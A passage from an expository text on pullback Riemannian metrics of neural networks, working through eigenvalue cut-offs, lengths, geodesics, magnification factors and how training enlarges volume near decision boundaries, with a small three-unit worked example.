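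### Eigenvalues close to zero

All this assumes that we can tell which eigenvalues are zero. Rounding errors turn exact zeros into tiny numbers, some of them negative, even though a true pullback metric of this kind has no negative eigenvalues. Real networks also have many directions with small but real effects, so researchers must choose a cut-off below which an eigenvalue counts as zero.

Keeping only the largest eigenvalues discards very different amounts in different networks. Bond and colleagues measured the share of the eigenvalues' sum that comes from the 20 largest. It was about 96% for one model that estimates depth, but only 33.4% for the summary vector that the image model DINOv2 produces. It was practically 100% for a model that predicts a camera's position, orientation and field of view, because this output has only nine numbers, so at most nine eigenvalues can be nonzero.

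A sensible cut-off for treating an eigenvalue as zero depends on the size of the step and how large a change in the output one is willing to ignore. A step of size s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ moves the output by about s√λ. If movements below 0.01 do not matter, one can ignore eigenvalues below 0.0001 for steps of size 1, but only those below 0.000001 for steps of size 10. The cut-off also affects SiMEC and SiMExp, because the smallest eigenvalue counted as non-zero determines the length of their steps.

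Even a carefully chosen cut-off only identifies null directions in the immediate surroundings of a point. In the three-unit network at x = 3, y = 0, with the hidden layer as the target, the eigenvalues are about 1 and 0.0001. The smaller one belongs almost exactly to the x direction, because the units that depend on x barely respond to small changes there. A cut-off at a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue would make x a null direction, even though moving x back to 0 lowers the probability of the first class from 0.88 to 0.50.

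### ReLU networks

In a ReLU network, the boundaries where units switch on or off divide the input space into regions. If the target is a hidden layer or the logits, J is constant within each region, and so is G if the target metric is Euclidean. The Fisher pullback still varies within a region because H depends on the prediction. G can jump at a boundary, so null directions can appear or disappear suddenly there.

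If ReLU replaces tanh in the three-unit network, the hidden units are ReLU(2x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(x + y). Length in the hidden layer is Euclidean here. Where x and y are both positive, all three units are on, and G has the rows (5, 1) and (1, 2), as it does at the origin of the tanh network. Where x is positive and x + y is negative, only the first unit is on. G then has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 0), so y is a null direction. Where x and y are both negative, every unit is off and G is zero, so that entire quarter of the plane is one equivalence class.

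So the classes in one network can have different dimensions, and the theory for smooth networks applies only within each region. An algorithm that follows null directions may accidentally cross an edge into a different class. Benfenati and Marta propose stopping it whenever an entry of G jumps by more than a set amount. They add that in high dimensions it may be better to skip this check, because it compares every entry of a very large matrix.

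Their theory for deep ReLU networks removes the edges from the input space, so each of their classes lies within a single region. But a set of inputs that share an output can continue across an edge. With the earlier readout, which adds the first and third units, the logit difference is ReLU(2x) + ReLU(x + y). The inputs for which it equals 1 form an unbroken path with two kinks. The path runs in the direction (1, −1) to the point (0, 1), then in the direction (1, −3) to (0.5, −0.5), and then straight down. G jumps at both kinks, so an algorithm that stops at every jump would find only one of the three pieces.

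## Measuring lengths, magnitudes and areas

Researchers rarely report the full matrix G. For an image classifier, it has as many rows as the image has pixel values, so they summarize it by a length, an angle, an area or some other number. Each summary loses some of the information in G. The three-unit network is small enough that all of these summaries can be calculated by hand. At the origin, with Euclidean length in the hidden layer, its Jacobian has the rows (2, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), and G has the rows (5, 1), (1, 2).

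### Lengths and angles

The length of a small step v is

√(v^T G v).

A unit step along x has length √5 ≈ 2.236, and a unit step along y has length √2 ≈ 1.414. These numbers are best read as rates, because a step of size 1 is too long for the linear approximation. A step of 0.01 along x moves the hidden activation by about 0.0224.

The angle θ between two small steps u and v follows from

cos θ = u^T G v / (length of u × length of v).

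For x and y, the cosine is 1 / (2.236 × 1.414) = 0.316, so the angle between their images in activation space is about 72 degrees. Brandon and colleagues interpret such angles as correlations between task variables. Changing either of two variables moves the activation in a similar direction if the layer encodes them in a correlated way, while the two movements are at right angles if the encodings are uncorrelated.

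*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) is one of the papers that look for this mixing in the off-diagonal entries of G. According to the paper, a representation keeps its inputs independent if the columns of J are nearly perpendicular. But the off-diagonal entries also shrink when the network responds less to all its inputs, so a smaller entry doesn't always mean less mixing. Between the origin and the point (1, 0) in the example, the off-diagonal entry falls from 1 to 0.18, but the cosine rises from 0.316 to 0.367 because the product of the column lengths shrinks by a larger factor.

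A unit can respond to more than one input even when the cosine is zero. For example, if two units compute x + y and x − y, the columns of J are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

### Eigenvalues and the trace

The directions that the network stretches most and least are the eigenvectors of G, which usually don't lie along the x and y axes. At the origin the eigenvalues are 5.30 and 1.70. Their square roots, 2.30 and 1.30, are the singular values of J and the largest and smallest factors by which the network stretches a small step. The most stretched direction is (1, 0.30), which is tilted from the x axis towards y because the two inputs add at the third unit. The least stretched direction, (1, −3.30), is perpendicular to it.

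The trace of G is the sum of its diagonal entries, here 5 + 2 = 7. It equals the sum of the eigenvalues and the sum of the squared lengths of unit steps along any full set of perpendicular directions. Dividing it by the number of dimensions gives the average squared length of a unit step in a random direction, 7/2 = 3.5.

Wang (2026), in *The Geometry of Memorization*, uses the square root of this average to study generative models. Its value at the origin of the example is 1.87. Wang's formal definition averages the lengths, which would give 1.84, but the proof and the algorithm average the squared lengths. The difference is small here but grows as the stretching becomes more uneven.

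The trace also limits how far the network can stretch a step in any direction. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) proves that the trace is at least the squared pullback length of every unit step, with equality only if all the columns of J are parallel. At the origin the trace is 7 and the largest squared length is 5.30. If the target is the two-class logit difference instead, J is the single row (3, 1), so the trace and the largest eigenvalue are both 10. A large trace can therefore come from one very sensitive direction or from moderate sensitivity in many directions.

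### Path length

To measure a longer journey, we have to add up the lengths of its small steps. For a path γ(t), with t running from 0 to 1, the length is

L = ∫ √(γ′(t)^T G(γ(t)) γ′(t)) dt,

where γ′(t) is the rate at which the path moves through the source space. As Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Metrics for Deep Generative Models*, explain, this is the ordinary length of the path that the network's activation traces out.

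Take the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) in the three-unit network. Several calculations claim to measure it:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Length under G at the start | 2.24 |
| Length under G at the end | 0.44 |
| Average of the two | 1.34 |
| Path length, by integration | 1.26 |
| Straight-line distance between the two activations | 1.23 |

Because the units' responses flatten out along the path, the metric at the start overestimates the length and the metric at the end underestimates it. The path length is slightly greater than the straight-line distance between the starting and ending activations because the activation follows a curve.

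Cavanagh and colleagues compared ways of measuring the distance between two versions of a message. Integrating the Fisher length along the line between them gave a rank correlation of 0.84 in Qwen3-0.6B and 0.91 in GPT-2 small, while using the metric at only one version gave 0.40 in both models. Averaging the lengths at the two versions gave 0.56 and 0.50. Most of the improvement therefore came from evaluating G between the two versions, at points that correspond to no text.

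The results also depended on the number of evaluation points. On 40 of the 200 messages in Qwen3-0.6B, two segments gave a correlation of 0.63, five gave 0.83 and ten gave 0.87. Going from five segments to ten still changed a typical length by 6%, so even ten may be too few for an accurate value. The correlation is with the difference between the model's predictions on the two messages. Integration takes more compute than running the model on both messages and comparing the predictions directly, so for these pairs it is useful only as a test of the geometry.

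### Geodesics

The distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them. A geodesic is a path in which every short enough stretch is the shortest path between the ends of that stretch. The whole geodesic need not be the shortest path between its ends. For example, the long way round a great circle between two points on a globe is a geodesic.

The straight path between the two inputs above has length 1.26, which is an upper limit on the distance between them. The lower limit is 1.23, the length of the straight line between their activations, because no path can be shorter than that line. The geodesic is therefore at most about 2% shorter than the straight path. In larger networks the two limits can be much further apart. Cavanagh and colleagues' path lengths are also upper limits, since they didn't search for shorter paths.

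Wurgaft and colleagues describe geodesics in activation space as straight lines under a flat Euclidean metric and, under a pullback metric, as paths whose outputs follow a geodesic in the output space. This is why pullback geodesics are used in steering. They are not always unique, because if the metric has null directions, a path can detour along them without becoming longer.

Finding a geodesic usually requires numerical optimization. *Curveball Steering* (2026) represents the path by a sequence of points, fixes the two ends and moves the others by gradient-based optimization. It minimizes the path's energy,

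E = ∫ γ′(t)^T G(γ(t)) γ′(t) dt,

which is the formula for length without the square root. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* says that a curve minimizes length if and only if it minimizes energy. This needs a qualification. Length does not depend on the speed at which t runs along the path, but energy does. E is never less than L², and the two are equal only if the activation moves at constant speed. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 0), with x increasing steadily, L² is 1.59 and E is 1.95. Minimizing energy therefore finds a shortest path and also spaces its points evenly, as measured in the target space.

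Chen and colleagues instead train a small neural network to output the path, minimizing the path's length directly. They tried this in the latent space of a generative model of handwritten digits. For one pair of digits, the straight path had length 74.3 and the geodesic 62.9. The straight path passed through four digit classes and the geodesic through two, and the images changed more smoothly along the geodesic.

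Another of their experiments shows that a geodesic, the shortest path under the chosen metric, may not pass through realistic data. They trained a model on small images of a pendulum and expected the geodesic between two images to pass through images of the pendulum at intermediate angles. With the original metric, however, the straight path could be shorter than the path along the data. They had to shrink the smaller singular values of G relative to the largest before the shortest paths followed the data. After this change, the average lengths over 100 pairs were 0.319 for the geodesics, 0.353 for paths along the data and 0.820 for straight paths.

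### Area and the magnification factor

At the origin, consider a small square whose sides lie along x and y. The network maps it approximately to a parallelogram in the activation space, whose sides are multiples of (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). For a unit square, the linear approximation gives a parallelogram with area

2.236 × 1.414 × sin(72°) = 3.

A square with side 0.01 has an area of 0.0001, and its image has an area of about 0.0003. The network therefore enlarges small areas about threefold near the origin.

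The same number comes from the determinant of G. If the sides of a parallelogram are a and b, and θ is the angle between them, then

area² = |a|² |b|² sin²θ = |a|² |b|² − (a · b)².

The squared lengths |a|² and |b|² are the diagonal entries of G, and a · b is the off-diagonal entry. The right-hand side is therefore det G, which is 5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 9. Its square root, √det G, is 3 here and is called the magnification factor, a term Chen and colleagues take from a 1997 paper by Bishop and others. With more than two inputs, the factor is how much small volumes are enlarged.

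We can check the result without using G. We choose two of the three hidden units, take their rows of J and calculate the determinant of the resulting 2 × 2 matrix.

- The first and second units have rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), with determinant 2.
- The first and third units have rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), also with determinant 2.
- The second and third units have rows (0, 1) and (1, 1), with determinant −1.

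The squares are 4, 4 and 1, which add up to 9. The absolute value of each determinant is the area of the parallelogram's projection onto the plane of two units. The parallelogram's squared area is the sum of the squared areas of these projections, just as the squared length of a vector is the sum of its squared coordinates.

The magnification factor also depends on the target metric. Doubling the length assigned to movement of the third unit gives G the rows (8, 4) and (4, 5) and raises the factor from 3 to √24 ≈ 4.90, with the network unchanged.

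### The formula for one hidden layer

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues generalize this sum to any network with one hidden layer. Let d be the number of inputs, and suppose there are at least d hidden units. As before, s_j is the slope of the activation function at unit j. Leaving out the factor that averages over the units,

det G = the sum over every set S of d units of (det W_S)² × (the product of s_j² over the units in S),

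where W_S is the d × d matrix of weights from the inputs to the units in S.

In the area formula for two inputs, a pair of units contributes only if both respond to small changes and their weight vectors are not parallel. A single responsive unit adds no area on its own, because it can only move the activation along one line. However, each unit contributes separately to the trace, which is the sum over units of s_j² times the squared length of w_j.

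The example shows this as x increases:

| Quantity | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the x direction | 2.236 | 0.443 | 0.071 |
| Length of the y direction | 1.414 | 1.085 | 1.002 |
| Cosine of the angle between them | 0.316 | 0.367 | 0.070 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 5.30 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | 1.70 | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| Trace | 7 | 1.37 | 1.01 |
| Magnification factor | 3 | 0.447 | 0.071 |

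Between (1, 0) and (2, 0), the trace falls by about a quarter, while the magnification factor falls by more than four fifths. At (2, 0), the first unit has almost stopped responding and the third has a slope of only 0.07, but the second still has its full slope of 1, which keeps the trace above 1. The magnification factor measures area, which depends on at least two units responding, and nearly all of the remaining area comes from the second and third units together.

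If ReLU replaces tanh, the factor is constant within each region of the input plane where the same set of units is on. It is 3 where all three units are on, 2 where only the first and third are on, 1 where only the second and third are on, and 0 where fewer than two are on. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also plot this factor for ReLU networks, although their theory assumes a smooth activation function.

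Their formula divides each entry of G by the number of hidden units, so the metric is an average over units. This makes the magnification factor at the origin of the example 1 instead of 3. Dividing by the number of units affects comparisons between networks of different widths, but not between points in one network.

The formula is more useful for understanding than for computing. With 10 inputs and 20 hidden units, the sum already has 184,756 terms.

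### Volume in many dimensions

The magnification factor is the product of the stretch factors in all directions, so it quickly becomes enormous or tiny in high dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and if a network stretched every direction by 10%, volumes would grow by a factor of about 3 × 10³². A CIFAR10 image has 3072 values, and if every direction were stretched by 30%, volumes would grow by a factor of about 10³⁵⁰, which is too large for the usual 64-bit floating-point format.

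Researchers therefore usually report a logarithm. If λ_i are the eigenvalues of G and σ_i are the singular values of J,

log √det G = ½ × the sum of log λ_i = the sum of log σ_i.

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues use base-10 logarithms for their image classifiers, so an increase of 1 means that local volume has become ten times as large. In 784 dimensions, the logarithm rises by 1 whether the network stretches every direction by about an extra 0.3% or stretches one direction ten times as much and leaves the rest unchanged.

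The sum of logarithms also has a meaning in probability. In a generative model that maps latent vectors to data one-to-one, the entropy of the data it generates equals the entropy of the latent vectors plus the average of ½ log det G, so volume is the right quantity for measuring how widely the model spreads its outputs. *Lifting Architectural Constraints of Injective Flows* (2023) uses this relation to measure that spread in a model of handwritten digits.

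The magnification factor is often less suitable for studying a representation, because shrinking in one direction can hide stretching in another. Wang gives the example of a map that shrinks lengths a hundredfold in one direction and stretches them a hundredfold in another. Its magnification factor is 0.01 × 100 = 1, the same as for a map that changes nothing.

Wang's alternative, the root-mean-square stretch, is 70.71 in this case. Wang argues that it keeps the collapse of the first direction from being hidden, but the large stretch accounts for almost all of its value. It would still be 70.71 if the first direction kept its original length, so it doesn't detect the collapse.

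Comparing the two measures shows how evenly the map stretches different directions. Wang proves that √det G is at most the root-mean-square stretch raised to the power d, the number of dimensions. The two quantities are equal only if the map stretches every direction equally. At the origin of the three-unit network they are 3 and 3.5, so the stretching is fairly even. In Wang's example they are 1 and 5000, so the stretching is very uneven, but one still needs the eigenvalues to find out which directions are responsible.

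Very small eigenvalues can also make the magnification factor unreliable, because an eigenvalue of 10⁻¹² lowers its base-10 logarithm by 6 even if rounding error produced that eigenvalue. If G has null directions, one can multiply only the non-zero singular values, and *Latent Geometry and Memorization in Generative Models* (2017) explains that the result measures volume on the lower-dimensional surface onto which the map flattens its inputs. But treating an eigenvalue of 10⁻¹² as zero then makes the reported volume a million times larger. Anyone comparing log-volumes should therefore report the cut-off and the number of eigenvalues above it.

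### Area in a chosen plane

Measuring area in just two directions also avoids these problems. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (Richards, 2026) does this in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 2304 numbers in each activation. The source is the activation after layer 12 at the last token of a passage, and the target is the activation after layer 13 at the same token.

Let d₁ and d₂ be two unit directions in the source space, and let D be the matrix with these directions as its columns. The network maps them to Jd₁ and Jd₂, and the metric on the plane is the 2 × 2 matrix

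M = (JD)^T (JD) = D^T G D.

This is the chain rule again, where D is the Jacobian of the map from two coordinates in the plane to an activation. As with G, √det M is the area of the parallelogram spanned by Jd₁ and Jd₂.

Richards draws a small loop around a centre c by moving to

c + r (cos t d₁ + sin t d₂)

as t goes from 0 to 2π. The pullback area inside the loop is approximately πr² √det M. Richards leaves out π, which makes every area smaller by the same factor and does not affect comparisons between planes. The result is an approximation for another reason too, since it uses M at the loop's starting point and assumes that M hardly changes inside the loop.

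In the three-unit network at the origin, a loop of radius 0.1 with x and y as its two directions encloses an area of about π × 0.01 × 3 = 0.094, or 0.03 without π. Replacing y with the unit direction halfway between x and y gives M the rows (5, 4.24) and (4.24, 4.5) and lowers √det M from 3 to 2.12, although J has not changed. The area falls because the loop is now a narrow ellipse that encloses less of the input plane.

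√det M therefore depends on both how much the network enlarges areas and the angle between the two chosen directions. Dividing by the sine of their ordinary angle gives the network's enlargement alone, which here is 2.12 / sin(45°) = 3. This matters in Richards's case because many of the directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, and these directions need not be perpendicular. √det M without this correction is the right factor for the area inside the loop.

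A plane can have positive area even when G has null directions, as long as J does not collapse the plane to a line or a point. Richards excludes planes that J nearly collapses by requiring det M to exceed 0.413. But two directions out of 2304 give very little information about the rest, so the result depends heavily on which two are chosen.

### In-plane magnitude

Richards also needed to compare planes in which the activation has a similar size, because a difference in size might explain a difference in the rotation measured around the loops (see "Curvature and holonomy"). For this purpose Richards defines the in-plane magnitude of an activation h as

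mag(h) = ‖JD a‖ = √(a^T M a), where a = M⁻¹ (JD)^T (Jh).

The calculation first applies J to the whole activation h, as if h were a small step. It then finds the combination of Jd₁ and Jd₂ closest to Jh. The two entries of a are the coefficients of Jd₁ and Jd₂ in this combination. The length of this combination in the target space is the final result.

The result is the length of the orthogonal projection of Jh onto the plane spanned by Jd₁ and Jd₂. Da is the corresponding part of h in the source space. The remainder, h − Da, is perpendicular to d₁ and d₂ under the pullback metric, but not necessarily in the ordinary Euclidean sense.

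The three-unit network has only two inputs, so any plane would contain the whole input. The calculation works the same way for a line. For the input h = (1, 1) and the direction d = (1, 0), with J evaluated at h, Jd is (0.141, 0, 0.071) and Jh is (0.141, 0.420, 0.141). The coefficient a is 1.2, and the magnitude is 1.2 × 0.158 = 0.19. An ordinary projection of (1, 1) onto the x axis would give a coefficient of 1. The coefficient a is larger because y also moves the third unit, so part of the effect of y resembles an effect of x.

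### Measuring from the origin

In-plane magnitude applies the metric G at h to the vector h itself, which starts at the origin and may be very long. But G at h only measures small steps that start at h, so it is unclear what the resulting number means, even though the formula always produces one.

The length of a vector h under the pullback metric at h does not measure how far the network's activation moves between the origin and h. In the three-unit network, the vector (1, 0) has length 0.44 under the metric at (1, 0), while the hidden activation moves by 1.23 between the origin and that point. For (2, 0), the movement increases to 1.39, but the vector's length under the metric at (2, 0) falls to 0.14.

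The calculation does give the size of the output for networks in which multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number, because Jh then equals the output at h. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property. In the ReLU version of the example, the Jacobian at (1, 1) maps (1, 1) to (2, 1, 2), which is also the hidden activation there.

Language models generally lack this property. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, multiplied the ordinary Jacobians of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models by their input embeddings and did not recover the models' outputs. Golden recovered the outputs almost exactly, with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶, by treating the attention weights and other non-linear factors as constants when differentiating. But this produces a different matrix, which does not describe how the output responds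 to small changes in the input and so cannot replace J in the pullback metric.

In-plane magnitude is valid as a local measure of sensitivity to proportional changes. Increasing the in-plane part of h by 1% moves the target activation by about 0.01 × mag(h), or about 0.45 if the magnitude is 45. This interpretation doesn't require the metric at h to be accurate all the way back to the origin.

Richards relies on more than this local meaning when matching planes. To give an activation a target magnitude m, Richards multiplies its in-plane part by m / mag(h) and leaves the rest unchanged. The loop's centre is therefore

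c = h + (m / mag(h) − 1) Da.

The magnitude would scale in proportion if it were calculated with G at h, but G may be different at c. In the three-unit network, using this rule to double the magnitude of (1, 0) from 0.44 to 0.89 moves the input to (2, 0), where the local metric gives a magnitude of 0.14, two thirds lower than at (1, 0).

This is an extreme case, because tanh units saturate. A transformer layer adds its contributions to the incoming activation instead of replacing it, and computes them from a normalized copy of it. Lengthening h by 1% therefore adds 1% of h to the output and leaves the attention step's contribution unchanged, apart from tiny numerical effects. Only the contribution of the second step, a small feed-forward network, changes. For a single layer, Jh may then be fairly close to h, and the magnitude may change much less abruptly than in the example.

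Still, the moves from h to the centres of Richards's loops are not small. The loops have a radius of 0.6% of the activation's length. The median distance from h to the centre is 10.6 radii (about 6% of the activation's length) for planes built from two active features, and 13.9 radii (about 8%) for planes that pair an active feature with an inactive one. For one plane in twenty of each kind, the distance exceeds 18% and 31% of the activation's length, respectively.

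*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) tested the linear approximation given by a single layer's Jacobian. For 46 Jacobians, it added multiples of a given vector to the layer's input and compared the response with the linear prediction. The error was about 5% for multiples below a tenth. The test used different vectors and step sizes from Richards's, so it does not settle whether the approximation holds over Richards's distances. Richards recalculates the Jacobian at the points of each loop, so the areas do not depend on this approximation, but the matching of magnitudes does. Calculating mag(c) with the Jacobian at c would show directly how well the planes match.

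An input's length under the local metric also depends on the choice of origin. Suppose we record the first input of the three-unit network as x + 10 and change the first layer's biases to subtract the 10. The network computes the same function, and G is the same at corresponding points. But the input (1, 0) becomes (11, 0), and its length under the local metric rises from 0.44 to 4.87. The lengths of steps between inputs do not change, because the added constant cancels. Zero is less arbitrary in a language model that normalizes activations by their distance from zero, but it still need not be a typical activation or a natural starting point for a path.

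One can measure how far an activation is from a reference, such as the average activation on a dataset, by integrating the metric along a path between them or by comparing the network's outputs at the two ends. Both methods avoid applying the metric at one point to a long vector, but the path may pass through activations that the model never produces.

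## How training changes local lengths and areas

The weights of the three-unit network are arbitrary, so its lengths and areas are unrelated to any task, but training may change them in ways that reflect the task. The best-known hypothesis is that a classifier learns to enlarge small areas of the input space near the boundary between two classes, where similar inputs have different labels.

### Enlarging the boundary by hand

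The hypothesis goes back to Amari and Wu, who enlarged these areas on purpose. They worked with support vector machines, which map inputs into a feature space and separate the classes there with a flat boundary. The boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples, called support vectors. The machine needs only the dot product of each pair of feature vectors, and the function that gives this dot product is the kernel. Amari and Wu used the Gaussian kernel,

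K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²).

Its pullback metric is the identity matrix divided by σ², so a step has the same length wherever it starts and whichever way it points.

They first trained a machine with this kernel to find the support vectors. Then they multiplied the feature vector of each input x by a number c(x), which is a sum of bumps of width τ centred on the support vectors. This changes the metric from G to

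c² G + ∇c ∇c^T,

where ∇c is the gradient of c. The first term multiplies every length by c, and the second adds length in the directions in which c changes. Most support vectors lie near the boundary, so a suitable τ makes the magnification factor large there. Finally, they trained the machine again with the new kernel.

In their first test, a sine curve divided a square into two classes, and the machine had 100 training points. With τ = 0.25, the share of the square it misclassified fell from 8.0% to 4.2%. With τ = 0.1, the magnification broke up into separate spots and the error was 7.2%. With τ = 0.5, the magnification spread over the whole square and the error was 7.7%.

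The second test used medical records of breast tumours, with 200 cases for training and 200 for testing. The number of test errors fell from 9 to 7 with τ = 0.3, but rose to 11 with τ = 0.2, the value given by Amari and Wu's rule of thumb. A difference of two cases is too small to establish much, especially as they compared the values of τ on the test cases. The sine-curve result is stronger, though it comes from one random draw of training points.

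### The geometry of random networks

In *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?* (2026, first released in 2023 under a different title), Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues asked whether ordinary training produces this magnification without anyone building it in. They first needed to know the geometry of a network with random weights so that they could identify what training changed.

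They derived it for a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer. The weights are independent Gaussian numbers with variance σ², and the biases have variance ζ². The metric is

G = e^Ω (I + 2Ω′ x x^T),

where Ω depends only on the squared norm ‖x‖² and Ω′ is its derivative. The factor e^Ω is σ² times the average squared slope of the activation function, when the input to a unit is a Gaussian number with variance σ²‖x‖² + ζ².

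A unit step at right angles to x has squared length e^Ω, and a unit step along x has squared length e^Ω(1 + 2Ω′‖x‖²). The two squared lengths and the magnification factor depend only on how far x is from the origin.

The symmetry comes from the Gaussian distribution of the weights, which is the same in every direction. For a finite network, G is an average over the units of s_j² w_j w_j^T, where w_j is the unit's weight vector and s_j its slope. With infinitely many units, this becomes an average over the Gaussian distribution. Rotating the input is equivalent to rotating all the weight vectors the other way, which leaves their distribution unchanged. G can still differ between the direction of x and the directions perpendicular to it, because s_j depends on the component of w_j along x.

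As an example, take two inputs, σ = ζ = 1 and the activation function erf(z/√2), which has an S shape much like that of tanh. The formula then gives a magnification factor of about

1.10 / (3 + 2r²)

at distance r from the origin. It falls from 0.37 at the origin to 0.22 at r = 1 and 0.10 at r = 2, and it is constant on every circle around the origin. With the activation function z² it would grow outwards instead. An untrained network can therefore have a clear pattern of magnification, but the pattern consists of rings and has no relation to the task, unless the task depends only on the input's norm.

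Training does not always remove the rings. Some very wide networks learn a task while their hidden activations barely change, which is called lazy learning, and these networks keep the geometry they started with. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained networks on XOR, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is positive. As they widened the hidden layer from 10 to 500 units, the magnification factor became closer to circular, even though the wider networks learned the XOR boundary sooner. The task has only four training points, but the result suggests that a network can classify correctly without magnifying the boundary.

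In one simple case, they could calculate how training breaks the symmetry. They took a Bayesian network, meaning a probability distribution over networks, with n hidden units that square their inputs and no biases, and required it to give the right output for a single example. For the XOR point (1, 1), whose answer is 0, this multiplies the average magnification factor by approximately

1 − (1/n)(4ρ⁴/3 + 4ρ² + 1),

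where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the training point and the input at which we measure. With 100 hidden units, areas shrink by about 6.3% on the line through the origin and the training point, but only by 1% on the line at right angles to it.

### Magnification in trained classifiers

No comparable formula exists for ordinary training, so the rest of the evidence is experimental. The first networks had two inputs and one hidden layer of 5, 20 or 250 units, and they had to separate the points on either side of a sine curve, as in Amari and Wu's test. Before training, the peaks of the magnification factor had no clear relation to the curve, and in the widest network the pattern was roughly circular. After training, the factor was largest near the peaks of the curve at all three widths. The shape of the curve was hard to make out with 5 units, but with 250 units there was a clear ridge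 close to the boundary. The wide XOR networks had no such ridge, so width alone does not determine whether training reshapes the geometry.

A network with three hidden layers of eight units each magnified the boundary in every layer. The contrast between the boundary and the rest of the plane grew from the first layer to the last.

The input space for MNIST has 784 dimensions, too many to map in full, so Zavatone-Veth and colleagues measured the magnification factor along the straight line between two test images. Each point on this line is a pixel-by-pixel blend of the two images. Their network had 2000 hidden units and reached over 95% accuracy. Before training, the factor varied along the line with no clear structure. After training, it was largest around the middle, near the point where the predicted digit changes, and it tapered off towards the two real images. They also blended images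 of a 7, a 6 and a 1 in varying proportions, and found that the factor was large near the equal blend, where several decision boundaries meet.

The largest network they tested was ResNet-34, an image classifier with 34 layers, trained on CIFAR10. They replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape, and the network reached 92% test accuracy. It maps 3072 pixel values to 512 features in its last hidden layer. At least 2560 directions are therefore null, so they calculated volume from the non-zero eigenvalues. Volume was again largest near the boundaries and smallest well inside a class, although the pattern was less clear than for MNIST. A ReLU version gave similar results.

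They repeated the measurement with the metric pulled back from each of the network's four blocks of layers. All four blocks magnified the boundary. The contrast was weakest in the first block and strongest in the last.

Two further tests suggest that blending images is not enough by itself to raise the volume. Volume varied only slightly across blends of three frog images that the network classified correctly. In blends of three aeroplane images, one of which the network misclassified as a ship, volume rose near the boundary created by that mistake. Magnification therefore follows the network's decision boundary even where that boundary is wrong, so a ridge of high volume is not evidence that the classification is correct.

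The word "magnify" can also mislead, because at the sample images whose eigenvalues were plotted, most of the eigenvalues fell during training, and the volume fell with them. The plots best support the relative claim that training leaves the volume near a boundary larger than the volume at real images. At least part of this contrast comes from shrinkage at the real images.

Training without labels can produce the same pattern. The Barlow Twins method trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image, while discouraging the features from duplicating one another. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 this way and then fitted a linear classifier to its features. The classifier was 70% accurate on test images, and volume was largest near its decision boundaries.

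With SimCLR, another method that uses no labels, volume instead dipped at the boundaries. They suggest this happened because SimCLR scales every feature vector to length 1, so the target space is a sphere and the Euclidean metric on unscaled features is the wrong one to pull back. The metric on the sphere ignores changes in a feature vector's length and divides all other movement by that length. If blended images have unusually short feature vectors, using this metric would raise the volume at the boundaries relative to the real images. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, so SimCLR remains an exception to the hypothesis for now.

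### Logical functions of two angles

Brandon and colleagues avoid blended images by using inputs whose geometry they know exactly, as in the task with two angles. The set of all pairs of angles is a torus, the surface of a ring. As measured by the trace of G, the hidden layer stretches the edges of the half-circles, while the output stretches the places where the answer changes. This difference appeared for both AND and OR, and also when the inputs came from a plane instead of a torus.

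A calculation for AND makes the hidden-layer pattern less mysterious. They consider a linear network, in which the hidden units simply add up weighted inputs, and let a half-circle run from 0 to π. The correct answer is correlated with the sines of the two angles but not with the cosines. Training therefore strengthens the weights on the sines and leaves the weights on the cosines at their initial values. Before training, a very wide hidden layer gives each angle the same constant length everywhere. After training, G is approximately ½a² times the matrix with rows

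(cos²θ₁, cos θ₁ cos θ₂), (cos θ₁ cos θ₂, cos²θ₂),

plus a remainder that comes from initial weights that training has not changed. The number a measures the strength of the learned weights.

If we ignore the remainder, a small step in θ₁ has a length proportional to |cos θ₁|, which is greatest at 0 and π, the edges of the half-circles, and zero halfway between them. This is because the hidden layer responds to the sine of the angle, which changes fastest at the edges. Flattening by saturation cannot be the cause, because the network has no saturating units.

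The same factor appears in non-linear networks. A network with four tanh units that learned XOR also put almost no weight on the cosines. If those weights are exactly zero, each entry of G is a product of two cosines and a term containing the units' slopes. The tanh units can sharpen the stretching at the edges, but part of the stretching comes from the shape of the input circles.

In an XOR network with two hidden layers, the first layer had the simple pattern of stretching at the edges of the half-circles. A network with one hidden layer performed about as well, but its metric had extra structure. Brandon and colleagues attribute this to the single layer having to sort the angles into half-circles and compute XOR at the same time.

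They also compared lazy learning with rich learning, in which training changes the hidden representation substantially. Small initial weights lead to rich learning and large ones to lazy learning. Both kinds of network learned XOR, and their output metrics were large near the task's boundaries. In the hidden layer, the rich networks stretched steps near the edges of the half-circles, while the lazy networks' metric was large all over the torus and varied randomly.

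Only the rich networks gave correct answers in a patch of the torus that Brandon and colleagues had left out of the training data. Learning to ignore the cosines, which are useless inputs here, seems to explain this success better than learning to enlarge a boundary. An angle θ and its mirror image π − θ have the same sine, so a network that ignores the cosines must treat them alike. What it learns from examples in one half of a half-circle therefore also applies to the other half.

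The rich networks were also less sensitive than the lazy networks to noise in their inputs. Their advantage grew when the torus sat in a higher-dimensional space, because such a space has more directions that lead off the torus, and rich networks compress those directions. Noise in the angles affected rich and lazy networks equally, because they compute nearly the same function of the angles.

Noise during training also changes the metric. When Brandon and colleagues randomly shifted the angles in the training examples, the metric near the boundaries became smaller and changed less abruptly. The outputs there moved closer to 0.5, as they should, because a noisy angle near a boundary could belong to either half-circle.

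### Recurrent networks

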